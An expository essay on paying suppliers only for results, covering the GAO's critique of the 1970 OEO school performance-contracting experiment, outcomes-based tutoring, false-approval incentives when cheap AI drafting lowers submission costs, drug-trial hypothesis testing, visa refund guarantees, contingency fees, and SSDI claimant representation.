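GAO thought the experiment had been too badly run to support that conclusion. The agency running the experiment had meant to assign schools at random but instead gave the firms the weakest schools in each district. The control students started ahead in 119 of 212 comparisons, and the firms' students in only 18. Since students who start ahead usually gain faster, this probably hurt the firms' results. Nobody checked whether teachers in the control schools were teaching to the tests themselves, and some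 control classes had more than twice as much teaching time. The opening tests were chaotic in places, and one monitor described students sleeping or marking answers at random.

These serious faults leave open whether the firms taught slightly better or slightly worse than the schools, and make it hard to believe that they taught much better. Putting the whole fee at risk gave the firms a strong reason to try, but it could not give them a method that worked. GAO found that none of the six had shown the proven techniques that OEO had originally asked for.

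The firms also did poorly on the tests that determined their pay. Before any adjustments, they had earned an average of 33% of the possible total, so if they were teaching to those tests, they had limited success. Comparing each student's gains on the payment and evaluation tests would have shown OEO how much of the improvement it was paying for carried over. OEO had planned to include the payment scores in its wider analysis, but dropped most of that work during the year, partly because of rising costs.

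### When the supplier writes the test

The other 25% of the fee depended on five shorter tests during the year, and OEO's precautions for these failed. Each firm supplied the questions for its own tests, based on its own curriculum. A contractor was supposed to certify the tests as fair before anyone used them, but it ran out of time and later judged most of them deficient. At one firm, individual teachers made up the tests at their own schools.

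Students in grades 7–9 failed fewer than 8% of the mathematics tests they took in one district and more than 70% in another. OEO could not tell whether the difference reflected the teaching or the difficulty of the questions. A supplier that writes the test can raise its pass rate without teaching anyone anything, and the client has no way of knowing. GAO called these tests "virtually useless for evaluation" and a questionable basis for payment.

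A test can also miss real work when it doesn't match the lessons. *Case Studies in Educational Performance Contracting* (Carpenter, 1971) describes a reading program in two poor schools in Norfolk, Virginia. The students seemed happier and worked harder than those in regular classes, but their test results were disappointing, partly because the teachers had concentrated on vocabulary and word recognition while the test mostly covered comprehension. A firm with such results can reasonably teach more comprehension the next year. Whether that improves the lessons or is just teaching to the test depends on whether the test measured what mattered.

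Outside performance contracts, some of the best-known evidence of inflated scores comes from John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia doctor. Phelps recounts in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that Cannell wondered why the state's students kept beating the national average on a standardized test when West Virginia ranked low on other measures of academic performance. He looked into other states and tests, and published the results in 1987. The pattern suggests scores on a closely watched test can rise without the learning they are meant to represent. But the reward here was mainly good publicity, and comparing a state's rank on different measures is much cruder than giving the same students a second test.

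### When the client won't collect

According to GAO, the final payments to firms in the federal experiment bore little relation to how much the students had learned. OEO paid all the firms for "lost instructional time", at a cost of about $845,000. For one whole district and part of another, it switched from paying by results to covering the firms' costs, which added about $172,000.

Some of this was fair. Districts had not always supplied the promised number of students, teaching materials arrived late, and teachers in several places were openly hostile to the firms. But OEO had also put itself in a weak position. It had advanced the firms about $3.25 million during the year, and a fee paid in advance depends on results only to the extent that the client can get it back. OEO's own auditors warned that two of the six firms were too weak financially to guarantee repayment, and only one had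 managed to buy a bond to cover it. The estimated final bill for all six was $3.1 million, close to what they had already received.

The bidding may have made things worse, because OEO chose among the firms partly by how large a gain each would guarantee and at what price, which favored optimistic firms. GAO suspected that many of the later disputes arose because the firms had overstated what they could do. The Shanker Institute's *Performance Contracting* (January 1971) had already argued that teaching is too complex for anyone to guarantee results honestly, and compared the practice to quackery in medicine. These firms had promised specific gains, and a school district had no good way to tell which promises were reckless, though the comparison is a little unfair to a firm that promises only to forgo its fee.

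### Outcomes-based tutoring contracts

Versions of these contracts have returned in the past few years as outcomes-based contracting. Klein (2026) notes in *Should Districts Pay Vendors Based on Student Outcomes?* that school districts had for years paid tutoring and software companies the same amount whether or not their products worked. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting, a nonprofit that promotes outcomes-based contracts, counted five of them in 2022, worth $7.2 million, with 31% of the money tied to results. In 2025 it counted 46, worth $28 million, with 42% tied to results. The amount at risk grew from about $2.2 million to nearly $12 million.

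These vendors still risk much less of their fee than the firms of 1970 did on paper. That seems sensible, because a tutoring company can't make students turn up. Lu, Groom-Thomas and Loeb interviewed districts and vendors for *Exploring the Potential of Outcomes-Based Contracting* and heard that the contracts improved cooperation and data tracking, but that the financial risk to vendors was a problem. A vendor that keeps 58% of its fee whatever the results is more likely to survive a bad year, and the district is under less pressure to rescue it.

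Lu, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Contract?*, compared these agreements with traditional ones and found more in them about student outcomes and about what both sides must do to achieve them. According to the paper, the contract sets out the goals and how to measure them. The district and the vendor therefore agree on the test in advance, whereas a visa applicant and a lawyer must accept the government's standard. This lets the district insist on a test that the vendor neither wrote nor scores, but it also lets the vendor argue for a measure on which its product does well.

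The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. The Center commissioned WestEd (2026), a research organization, to study eight districts that adopted the contracts early. WestEd looked closely at the academic effects of four programs, and three produced measurable gains, according to the Center's *Proof Points* (2026). The districts spent about as much as under traditional contracts, K-12 Dive reported.

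But the districts had also received coaching from the Center, and WestEd could not separate the effect of the coaching from that of the contracts. FutureEd describes schools and vendors meeting regularly to go over student data, which might help under any kind of contract. A district that already wanted to pay for results may also manage its tutoring well. To isolate the effect of the payment terms, researchers would need to give similar districts the same tutoring and coaching, and vary only how the vendor gets paid.

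According to a news item listed on the Center's page for *What's in a Contract?*, Indiana has taken up the approach and wants to see reading gains before it pays. Dacia Toll, co-chief executive of the education software company Coursemojo, also argues for such contracts in an article linked from the Center's *Early Evidence Finds Outcomes Based Contracting Boosts Student Performance* (2026). It is hard to tell how many firms selling AI tutors have accepted these terms, because the Center's totals combine tutoring with all kinds of educational software.

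An AI tutor would make the choice of test more important. Dorsett needed access to the actual questions to teach them. A system that can write endless practice questions in the style of a published sample could drill students closely for a secure test without ever seeing it. The same system could just as easily give a struggling reader a hundred new passages at the right level. Both might raise the score that triggers the payment, so a district would need a second test, in a different format and with no money attached, to find out whether students had become better readers or had only been drilled for the first test.

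## Which cases get submitted when only approvals are paid

The firms in the federal school experiment taught the students the districts assigned them. A law firm or a drug company usually picks its own cases, and a fee that depends on approval affects which ones it picks. If a submission costs almost nothing to prepare, a supplier can gain from sending in work that should fail, but if preparation is expensive, it does better to turn weak clients away.

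Let α be the false-approval rate, F the fee due on approval and c the supplier's cost of preparing a submission. A worthless submission, meaning one that falls short of the standard, brings in αF on average. Sending it in pays if

αF > c

With F = $5,000 and α = 5%, the left side is $250. A human draft that costs $2,000 loses $1,750 on average, so a supplier who knows the case is worthless won't write it. An AI draft that costs $20 makes $230 on average. To deter the $20 draft just by being stricter, the reviewer would have to approve fewer than one in 250 worthless submissions, instead of one in 20.

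The cost of a submission includes whatever the supplier spends on checking the draft. One hour of a lawyer's time at $300 would raise the cost of the AI draft to $320 and make it unprofitable again. Attorney review catches errors, but its cost also deters suppliers from submitting cases that are unlikely to be approved, and would do so even if the lawyer changed nothing.

The client also has little reason to hold back a weak case. Under a fully contingent fee, the client owes no legal fees if the case fails, and risks only filing fees, time and any harm from having a denial on file.

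### What happens to the approved pool

Suppose suppliers send in 1,000 good submissions, and the reviewer approves 80% of them and 5% of the worthless ones.

| Worthless submissions | Good approvals | Worthless approvals | Worthless share of approvals | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 10 | 1% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 800 | 100 | 11% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 800 | 500 | 38% | 12% |

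The reviewer is equally accurate in every row. Someone who looked only at the approval rate might think the reviewer had become much stricter, while the approved pool was getting worse. The table also assumes that the reviewer reads 11,000 submissions as carefully as 1,200. Companies that pay outsiders to report software flaws have found that assumption optimistic.

### Trying again

A supplier can also submit the same worthless case repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval in 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Those attempts cost $280 with AI drafts and $28,000 with human ones. The first approval takes 20 attempts on average, so a supplier using AI drafts spends about $400 to earn $5,000.

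Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, points out that if one attempt loses money on average, many attempts do too, because the applicant pays again each time. Resubmitting a $2,000 draft therefore doesn't make it profitable on average. The argument is weaker when most of the cost is paid only once, as it might be for a firm that has built an AI system and can produce further versions for almost nothing. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, find that a reviewer needs to be stricter about multiple attempts when costs are fixed, but not when costs rise in proportion to the number of attempts. In the limit where all costs are fixed, one suitable rule is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of attempts. With 14 attempts and a 5% error rate, the reviewer would approve only about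 0.36% of worthless submissions on each attempt.

Real attempts are seldom independent. If a petition fails because the applicant has no evidence of a required achievement, 14 versions of it will probably fail for the same reason. Repetition helps most when the outcome depends on which reviewer gets the file or how closely the reviewer reads it.

### The same condition in drug trials

Economists and statisticians have studied this problem for drug regulators under the name principal-agent hypothesis testing. The principal is the regulator, and the agent is a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The regulator approves a drug if its trial results would be unlikely enough if the drug were ineffective. A test at the 5% level approves 5% of ineffective drugs.

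In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) considers a company that must pay for a trial before it knows the result. Rearranging the entry condition shows that the reviewer can deter every company that knows its drug is ineffective by keeping the false-approval rate below the cost of the trial divided by the company's gain from approval.

Tetenov argues that preventing false approvals should take priority because good ideas are scarce while the supply of bad ones is "almost unbounded". A reviewer who assumed the worst about applicants and couldn't discourage any of them could be safe only by approving nothing. The cost of a trial keeps companies with worthless drugs away, so the reviewer can approve some drugs. On this account, the test mainly serves to make companies act on what they already know about their drugs.

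*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts the resulting level at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the last stage before approval. The calculation divides the average trial cost, $119.2 million, by the average research spending per approved drug, $802 million, which is used as a proxy for profit. Drugs in the top tenth have about 5.5 times the average sales, which lowers the level to 2.7%. If approval rested on one test, the conventional 5% would be stricter than necessary for an ordinary drug and too loose for a top seller.

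In an example from *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), a drug trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

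Bates and colleagues also estimate how much a company would gain or lose on average by testing a placebo under simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, with trial costs of $50 million. If approval is worth $10 billion and requires two successful trials, the company loses about $44 million. If one success out of two is enough, it gains $444 million. The second rule is looser than the agency's normal practice, but the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. The estimates leave out lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which make testing a placebo less attractive.

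### What the decision to apply reveals

A costly application tells the reviewer something before anyone reads it. A company that expects at least to break even must think its chance of approval is at least c/F. The chance that a product is ineffective and gets approved anyway is at most α. Dividing the second by the first gives an upper limit on the share of approvals that are false:

share of approvals that are false ≤ αF/c

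Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) prove this result in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* and show that it holds even when companies misjudge their own products, as long as they don't lose money overall. The limit is 12.5% with the $2,000 draft and 1,250% with the $20 draft, which is no limit. The reviewer learns nothing about a case from someone's willingness to spend $20 on a 5% chance of $5,000.

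For drug trials, they advise setting the false-approval rate at about a quarter of c/F, which keeps false approvals to at most 25% of all approvals. They cite an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 drug candidates for every one they take to Phase III, so a small change in the odds could lead companies to revive many poor candidates.

### Rewards that only good products find worth seeking

The reviewer can also vary the reward with the trial result. In the first of the two papers by Bates and colleagues, a company chooses before the trial how much it may earn after each possible result. The reviewer accepts any schedule of earnings under which an ineffective product would earn, on average, no more than the trial costs. Such a schedule equals the trial cost multiplied by an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is ineffective.

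In the simplest version, with one kind of ineffective drug and a fixed maximum profit F, the company's best choice is still all or nothing. The false-approval rate is exactly c/F, where c is the cost of the trial. For a $10 million trial, the rate is 1% if approval is worth $1 billion and 10% if it is worth $100 million. Because the rate rises as the value of approval falls, an effective drug with a small market gets an easier test than it would under a uniform 5% rate.

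Stricter standards also drive away good products. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies that decide whether to apply and how large a trial to run. As the standard gets stricter, a product must be more effective to be worth submitting, so companies stop submitting some products that beat existing treatments, especially those with low revenue. A company that applies with a below-standard product runs the smallest trial the rules allow, since more data would make it clearer that the product falls short. A minimum trial size therefore helps by making it more expensive to apply and by reducing the role of luck.

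Another approach is to offer applicants a choice of tests. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, show how a menu of entry costs, rewards and standards can make applicants sort themselves. Suppose approval is worth $100 million. A strict test costs $10 million and approves 1% of ineffective drugs and 56% of effective ones. A lenient test costs $22 million and approves 5% and 80%. Expected profits, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

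| Company's estimate that its drug works | Strict test | Lenient test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $35 | $43 | Lenient |
| 20% | $2 | −$2 | Strict |
| 0% | −$9 | −$17 | Don't apply |

A confident company pays more for the easier test because it expects to benefit from it, while a doubtful company accepts the harder one. The reviewer can therefore tell what each company believes from the test it chooses, without having to ask.

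This analysis assumes that the applicant cannot change the results. Shi and colleagues consider experiments that companies register in advance or that outsiders verify. Visa petitions lack these safeguards, so a supplier can raise the false-approval rate, α, through persuasion while AI lowers the cost, c. If more persuasive writing doubled the false-approval rate to 10%, the most a supplier could profitably spend on a worthless case would rise from $250 to $500.

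### Cautious applicants and adaptive experiments

The basic entry condition assumes that suppliers care only about average profit, but many would rather avoid a gamble. If a worthless case loses money on average, a cautious supplier won't submit it either, so the deterrent still works. However, Bates and colleagues note that some applicants with good products may stay away too.

A lawyer with $2,500 in savings who values each doubling of wealth equally, a common way to model caution, would need a 67% chance of approval to spend $2,000 on a draft. A supplier who cared only about average profit would need just over 40%. For a $20 draft, the thresholds are 0.7% and 0.4%. Caution makes a large difference to expensive submissions and almost none to cheap ones, which are more likely to be worthless.

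*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) extends the limit on false approvals to cautious companies and to uncertain rewards, such as the income from a drug whose sales nobody can predict. As before, a company applies only if it thinks the chance that its product is ineffective is no higher than a certain level.

A company can also watch an experiment's results come in and stop the experiment when they look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, call a contract null-deterring if nobody with an ineffective product can profit on average, whatever rule they use for stopping. The contract may pay once at the end, or in installments that the company keeps even if later results are poor.

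One of their designs pays when the evidence score reaches set milestones. An ineffective product has at most a 1-in-10 chance of ever reaching a score of 10, and at most a 1-in-100 chance of reaching 100, however long the experiment runs. Suppose entry costs $10 million, and the contract pays $50 million at a score of 10 and another $500 million at 100. An ineffective product then earns at most $5 million on average from each milestone, so the two together can only cover the entry cost. If entry cost $20, the same rule would allow a $5,000 payment only at a score of 250 or more. Adaptive contracts handle strategic stopping well, but when entry is cheap, the reviewer must still demand much stronger evidence or pay much less.

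### Turning weak cases away

Most suppliers deal with clients whose cases fall somewhere between good and worthless. If a case costs c to prepare and earns a fee F only if approved, the supplier should take it when its chance of approval is above c/F. With a cost of $2,000 and a fee of $5,000, that means turning away anyone with less than a 40% chance. A flat fee of $5,000, paid whether or not the case is approved, would make those clients profitable.

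This filter saves reviewers' time and spares some people a hopeless application. It can also shut out people who deserve approval but have unusual or hard-to-document cases. The filter gets stricter when reviewers approve fewer cases. The national EB-1A approval rates that Espinoza Jaen reported fell below 40% in the spring of 2026, so a firm with these costs and fees would have turned away a case with average odds that it would have accepted a year earlier.

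A denial may also cost the supplier future business. If that loss is L, the supplier should take a case only when

p > (c + L)/(F + L)

With L = $3,000, the threshold rises from 40% to 63% for a $2,000 draft and from 0.4% to 38% for a $20 draft. A supplier that cares about its record may therefore refuse worthless cases even when drafting is nearly free, but one that can close and reopen under another name may still submit them.

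### Visa refund guarantees as evidence of selection

US immigration firms that promise refunds are fairly open about choosing their cases. WeGreened, the brand of Chen Immigration, chooses each client's terms after reviewing their credentials. According to its *USCIS Fee and Attorney Fee*, clients with strong objective credentials get "Approval or Refund", which returns the attorney fee after a denial. Clients with somewhat weaker cases may instead get a free second filing or standard service with no refund. The firm's *Reasons to Choose North America Immigration Law Group* says it offers the refund only when its evaluation "confirms a high probability of success."

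The results follow the same order. These are the success rates that WeGreened gives for January 2012 to December 2025:

| Petition | Refund service | Refiling service |
|---|---|---|
| EB-2 NIW | 99% | 97% |
| EB-1A | 91% | 86% |
| EB-1B (outstanding professors and researchers) | 98% | 93% |
| All | 98% | 92% |

Part of the six-point overall gap comes from the mix of petitions, since the harder EB-1A category makes up about 44% of approvals under the refiling service and 17% under the refund service. But the refund cases also do better within every category. The same firm prepares both groups, so the most likely explanation is that it can tell which cases are stronger. It may also work harder where it could lose its fee, though refiling for free also costs it money.

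The gap between WeGreened and everyone else is much larger. WeGreened (2026) reports a 99.5% success rate for NIW refund cases from 2020 to 2024. Mondaq puts the national NIW approval rate at about 96% in fiscal 2022, 80% in 2023 and 71% in 2024. WeGreened says its clients received 49.5% of all NIW approvals from April to June 2026, when the national rate was 55.3%. If the firm won between 90% and 99% of its cases that quarter, everyone else won about 40%.

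A gap that size could reflect careful selection, better petitions, or both. Published approval rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows how WeGreened's clients would have done with another lawyer. The most useful missing figure is the approval rate of people the firm turned away who then applied through someone else. If they were approved nearly as often as the firm's clients, preparation or poor screening would be a better explanation than selection.

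Selection can also lead to better cases. WeGreened offers some clients a refund if they first improve their credentials, and gives them guidelines for doing so. A researcher who publishes another strong paper as a result has a better case on the merits. But the firm mainly risks its money on strong cases, where extra work can change little. If a case already has a 99% chance of approval, more effort can add at most one percentage point, worth $50 on a $5,000 fee. The refund still gives the firm a reason not to let its work on those cases slip, but clients with less certain cases on the standard service don't get one, even though extra effort might matter more for them.

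Abachi Law, a smaller firm, waits longer to decide whether to offer a guarantee. According to Manifest Law's comparison of guarantees, Abachi decides only after a final review of the evidence, just before filing, and charges a separate nonrefundable fee, which works like an insurance premium. If Abachi charged $1,000 for a promise to refund a $10,000 legal fee after a denial, it would break even on the guarantee at a 90% approval rate. Clients with doubtful cases would be the most eager to buy the guarantee, so the firm has good reason to keep its right to refuse.

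### How a nonrefundable deposit weakens the filter

A deposit reduces what the supplier can lose. If the client pays D at the start and the rest of the fee on approval, the supplier gains from any case with

p > (c − D)/(F − D)

where F is now the total fee, including the deposit. For a $5,000 fee and a $2,000 cost:

| Nonrefundable deposit | Due on approval | Minimum chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
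| $0 | $5,000 | 40% |
| $1,000 | $4,000 | 25% |
| $1,500 | $3,500 | 14% |
| $2,000 | $3,000 | None |

A deposit of about $1,850 makes even a case with a 5% chance of approval profitable. Manifest Law keeps its first two payments after a denial, so if they cover the cost of preparing the petition, only the firm's reputation and its attorneys' outcome-based pay give it a reason to refuse weak cases. If a draft costs $20, a $20 deposit is enough to remove the financial risk of submitting a weak case.

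Suppliers have fair reasons to ask for deposits, since clients sometimes abandon a case halfway through and a small firm may not survive several denials in a row. A deposit probably makes clients only slightly more hesitant to file. Ignoring filing fees, someone who values a green card at $50,000 would risk a $2,000 deposit on any chance of approval above 4%. Most applicants also know less about their chances than the lawyer who accepts the deposit.

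## Contingency fees in litigation, disability claims and tax credits

A supplier working for a full contingency fee gets no deposit and is paid only if it succeeds. Personal injury lawyers in the United States work this way, as do the representatives who help Americans claim disability benefits and many of the advisers who help companies claim tax credits. In all three markets the fee is a share of the money won, but the checks on claims are very different.

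| Market | Who checks before payment | How closely | What a failed claim costs the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury lawsuits | The defendant or its insurer, with a court behind them | Closely, because the checker would have to pay | Months of work, plus experts and court costs |
| US disability benefits | A state examiner, then a judge on appeal | Every claim, against medical records | Some work at first, much more on appeal |
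| Tax credits | Often nobody | Many claims only after payment, if ever | The cost of preparing a form or a short report |

### Why lawyers turn cases down

Virtually every personal injury lawyer in the United States works on contingency, usually for 33% to 40% of the recovery, according to Stanford Law School's *Are Contingency Fees Competitive?* Suppose a lawyer would spend $12,000 in time and expenses on a claim that would recover $90,000 if it succeeded. A one-third fee would be $30,000, so by the entry condition for suppliers who earn only on approval, the lawyer needs at least a 40% chance of success to take the case.

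A client who cannot judge a case has to ask the lawyer whether to sue. The economists James Dana and Kathryn Spier explained in 1993 why a contingency fee makes the lawyer's advice easier to trust. A lawyer on an hourly rate earns more by saying yes, while a contingency lawyer who finds that the case is weak loses money by pursuing it. According to excerpts in Legal Examiner from an American Enterprise Institute report on contingent fees, someone whom a contingency lawyer turns away should conclude that the case has little chance.

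Contingency-fee lawyers select cases for profit, which only partly overlaps with merit, because they also consider the size of the claim. A 90% chance of winning $15,000 is worth $4,500 to a lawyer who takes a third, so no lawyer will spend $12,000 to pursue it. *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System* (Shepherd, 2014) reports a national survey of attorneys in which more than three-quarters said they rejected over 90% of the malpractice cases they screened. Many had to reject legitimate cases because of the economics of litigation. Shepherd also cites studies in which about 1% of hospital patients suffer negligence and fewer than 2% of those patients file a claim.

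The Congressional Budget Office took nearly the opposite view in 2004. Dwyer (2006) quotes its argument that contingency fees encourage lawyers to take many cases with a low chance of success and use the winning cases to subsidize the losing ones. Contingency fees do support such cases when the stakes are high enough, since a 5% chance of winning $6 million is worth $100,000 to a lawyer on a one-third share. But it is hard to see why a lawyer would spend the winnings from good cases on cases that lose money on average.

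### The opponent as reviewer

In most lawsuits, the approval that triggers the fee comes from the other side, when it agrees to settle. *Settlement Out of Court* (Danzon and Lillard, 1983) covers 5,832 medical malpractice claims that insurers closed in 1974 and 1976. Plaintiffs dropped 43% of them without receiving anything and settled 51%. The other 7% reached a verdict, and plaintiffs won 28% of those. More recently, 84% of cases in New York state courts settled between 2004 and 2013, according to *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017).

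Unlike a visa officer, an insurer pays for a false approval out of its own money, and it employs lawyers and doctors to look for holes in a claim. Danzon and Lillard found little sign that insurers routinely paid off worthless claims to avoid more expensive trials, although critics of the system often allege that they do. If insurers had been doing this, they should have been readiest to settle small claims, such as those for temporary injuries. Yet plaintiffs dropped about half of the temporary injury claims, compared with a quarter of those for permanent total disability. The settled claims also appeared stronger than the dropped ones, with a 57% to 77% chance of winning in court by the study's indirect estimates, compared with 39% to 53%.

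Those percentages are only estimates. Danzon and Lillard could not observe how a settled case would have gone at trial, so they inferred the likely outcome from the size of the settlement, assuming that both sides judged their chances correctly on average.

### What happened when states limited the fee

Several states capped contingency fees during the malpractice insurance crisis of the mid-1970s. Danzon and Lillard estimate that the caps raised the share of dropped claims by five percentage points, cut the average settlement by 9%, and reduced the share of claims going to verdict from 6.1% to 4.6%. They conclude that lawyers had not been earning windfalls on their marginal cases, since lawyers who were would have kept taking those cases for a smaller fee. The underlying estimate is borderline statistically significant, and the states were changing other malpractice laws at the same time.

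Helland and Tabarrok (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, studied the question again with two newer datasets. They compared states in 1992 and followed malpractice claims in Florida before and after a 1985 limit on contingency fees. Tabarrok gave the main figures in Marginal Revolution's *Give the Lawyer his Cut* (2005). Plaintiffs dropped 18% of cases without a settlement in states that restricted the fees, and 5% in states that didn't. Malpractice cases took 22% longer to settle in the restrictive states, and settlement times in Florida rose by 13% in the 300 days after the limit.

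Both studies found more dropped cases under fee limits, but they explain the pattern differently. In Danzon and Lillard's account, a smaller fee makes some cases no longer worth pursuing. If so, some of the dropped cases are good claims that lawyers would have pursued for a full fee. Helland and Tabarrok argue that the limits push lawyers toward hourly billing, which gives them little reason to screen cases, so they file more weak suits that are later dropped. On this account, the dropped cases are mostly weak claims that a contingency lawyer would have refused.

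Critics doubted that fee limits make lawyers switch to hourly billing. Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *More on Contingent Fees* (2005) that if a government banned tips, waiters' wages would rise, and that the main results were empirical anyway. The comparison with tips makes some switching plausible, but it can't show how much there was. Many injured people could not pay an hourly bill, so a lawyer who refused a capped fee might have lost the client. Either hourly billing or the loss of clients could explain a rise in dropped cases, and someone would have to examine the merits of those cases to tell which did.

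Engstrom and Holland-Stergar (2026), in *Competition and Contingency Fees*, interpret the evidence much as Danzon and Lillard do. They find that fee caps distort which cases lawyers accept and lead them to reject valid claims, and that disadvantaged clients lose the most. None of this work isolates the effect of the contingency fee itself, because it compares places and periods with different legal limits on the fee rather than similar clients who happened to pay in different ways.

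### Whether contingency lawyers settle too soon

A lawyer who bears all the costs of a case and receives a third of the proceeds has a reason to do too little work, as Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2001) explain in *Aligning the Interests of Lawyers and Clients*. Suppose $3,000 of extra preparation would raise the expected recovery by $6,000. The work is worth doing, but the lawyer would spend $3,000 to get $2,000 and so won't do it.

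Calandrillo and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that the fee gives lawyers too strong a reason to settle cases their clients should take to trial. Suppose the defendant offers $60,000, and a trial would cost the lawyer $15,000 and have a 75% chance of winning $100,000.

| | Settle | Go to trial (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Client receives | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Lawyer receives, after trial costs | $20,000 | $10,000 |
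| Total | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The lawyer wants to settle, while a client willing to gamble wants a trial, partly because the lawyer is paying for it. Their combined payoff is the same either way, so this kind of conflict does not prove that settling wastes money.

Danzon's *Contingent fees for personal injury litigation* (1983) is more favorable. It concludes that, when neither client nor lawyer minds risk, the contingency fee induces as much effort as a fully informed client would choose when paying by the hour, and that clients who do mind risk are better off with it. The data don't resolve the disagreement. Danzon and Lillard's malpractice claims settled for 74% of what a winning plaintiff would have received at trial, which would be reasonable if the plaintiff had a 74% chance of winning. But their estimates of those chances rely on the assumption that the parties settled sensibly, so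 they can't be used to test whether clients got a fair deal. Helland and Tabarrok's finding on delay doesn't help much either, because cases would settle faster both if lawyers avoided wasting time and if they gave in too early.

Early settlement is a smaller problem for quality than for the client, because even a lawyer who settles for a low sum must bring a claim that an opponent with money at stake would pay to resolve.

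### If lawsuits become cheaper to prepare

Price competition does little to pass savings on to clients. Only 4.4% of the 500 injury lawyers' websites that Engstrom and Holland-Stergar examined gave any information about the usual fee. They also describe several times when contingency lawyers found large savings and seem to have kept them. If AI cut the cost of the $90,000 claim from $12,000 to $3,000 and the lawyer still took a third, the lowest chance of success the lawyer could accept would fall from 40% to 10%. Some good small claims would become worth taking, along with weaker ones.

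Danzon and Lillard simulated a milder change. A 30% cut in the plaintiff's costs of going to court would have lowered the share of dropped claims from 42% to 40% and raised settlements by about 4%. The same cut in the defendant's costs would have reduced settlements by at least a fifth, because insurers could afford to fight more claims. The simulation covers only claims already filed, not the new ones that lower costs would attract. Still, it suggests that the result depends heavily on whether the checker's costs fall too.

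### Disability representatives and the fee from back pay

Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) pays a monthly benefit to former workers whose medical conditions prevent them from working. An examiner in a state agency makes the first decision, and people who are denied can eventually appeal to an administrative law judge. No opponent argues against the claim, so the examiner has to find its weaknesses, using the claimant's medical records and asking for another medical exam if necessary.

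In the period that Hoynes, Maestas and Strand studied in *Legal Representation in Disability Claims* (2023), a claimant's representative received 25% of the claimant's back pay, up to $6,000, and nothing if the claim failed or no back pay was due. The Social Security Administration takes the fee out of the back pay and sends it directly to the representative, who may be a lawyer or a qualified non-lawyer. These fees totaled $1.2 billion in 2019.

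Back pay covers the months from the start of the disability to the decision, minus a five-month waiting period. If a claimant becomes disabled on the day of applying and is due $1,282 a month, the average benefit in 2021, the representative earns nothing for approval after three months, about $2,240 after 12 months, and the $6,000 limit after 24 months. The contract therefore rewards both approval and delay. Staff at the agencies had accused some representatives of filing incomplete applications and ignoring requests to let the back pay build up.

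In a simple comparison of the 7.4 million applications from 2010 to 2014 that Hoynes and colleagues examined, claimants with a representative from the start were barely more likely to be approved initially, appealed much more often and had cases that took 17 days longer. But these claimants more often had back pain and similar conditions, which examiners approve less readily, and less often had terminal illnesses and other conditions that get fast approval. Representatives therefore don't simply take the surest winners, and the fee may help explain why, since an obvious case that an examiner approves in weeks produces little or no back pay.

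To get around the problem, Hoynes and colleagues used a change in when law firms sought clients. As judges' approval rate for appeals fell from 79% in 2008 to 55% in 2017, firms that had relied on appeals began looking for clients at the first stage. Claimants in areas where these firms handled more of the previous month's appeals were more likely to have a representative from the start, for reasons that had little to do with their own health. The estimates apply to the roughly one applicant in ten whose choice to have a representative from the start depended on whether such firms worked nearby.

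| Outcome | Average, all applicants | Estimated effect of early representation |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at the first decision | 32% | +23 percentage points |
| Appealed to a judge | 51% | −45 percentage points |
| Denied for insufficient evidence | 4.3% | +10 percentage points |
| Time to the final decision | 316 days | −316 days |
| Approved in the end | 47% | No detectable change |

The time saved can equal the length of an average case only because these applicants would otherwise have gone through long appeals. The estimates for first-stage approval and time saved are smaller and less precise when Hoynes and colleagues use other versions of their method, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

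### Whether the extra approvals were deserved

Representation led to many more approvals at the first stage but no detectable increase in final approvals. Hoynes and colleagues conclude that it mostly got earlier awards for people who would have won on appeal. Nearly all the extra first-stage approvals were for conditions on Social Security's official list of impairments severe enough to qualify automatically. The list is long and technical, so a representative who can match an applicant's records to it persuades in a useful way, by making real merit easier for the examiner to see. The gains were concentrated among people with mental impairments.

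This is good evidence that the approvals were deserved by the system's own standard, but weaker evidence that they were medically correct, because the benchmark is what the agency and its judges would eventually have decided. The judges' standards also changed a great deal in those years. Nobody independently re-examined these claimants' medical conditions, whereas the researchers in New Delhi gave new drivers a second test. The total could also have stayed the same because some people gained an award while others gave up one they would have won. Among claimants with muscle and joint conditions other than back trouble, early representation lowered the final approval rate. Representatives seem to give up on cases after a first denial, and clients may take that as a sign to stop.

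Representatives did not significantly lengthen the examiner's work in this study, so the fears about delay were mostly wrong for these cases. The representatives also got the agency to accept earlier starting dates for their clients' disabilities, which increases the back pay and the fee without delaying the decision. Some of those dates may have been more accurate and others only more generous, but the data are not enough to distinguish them.

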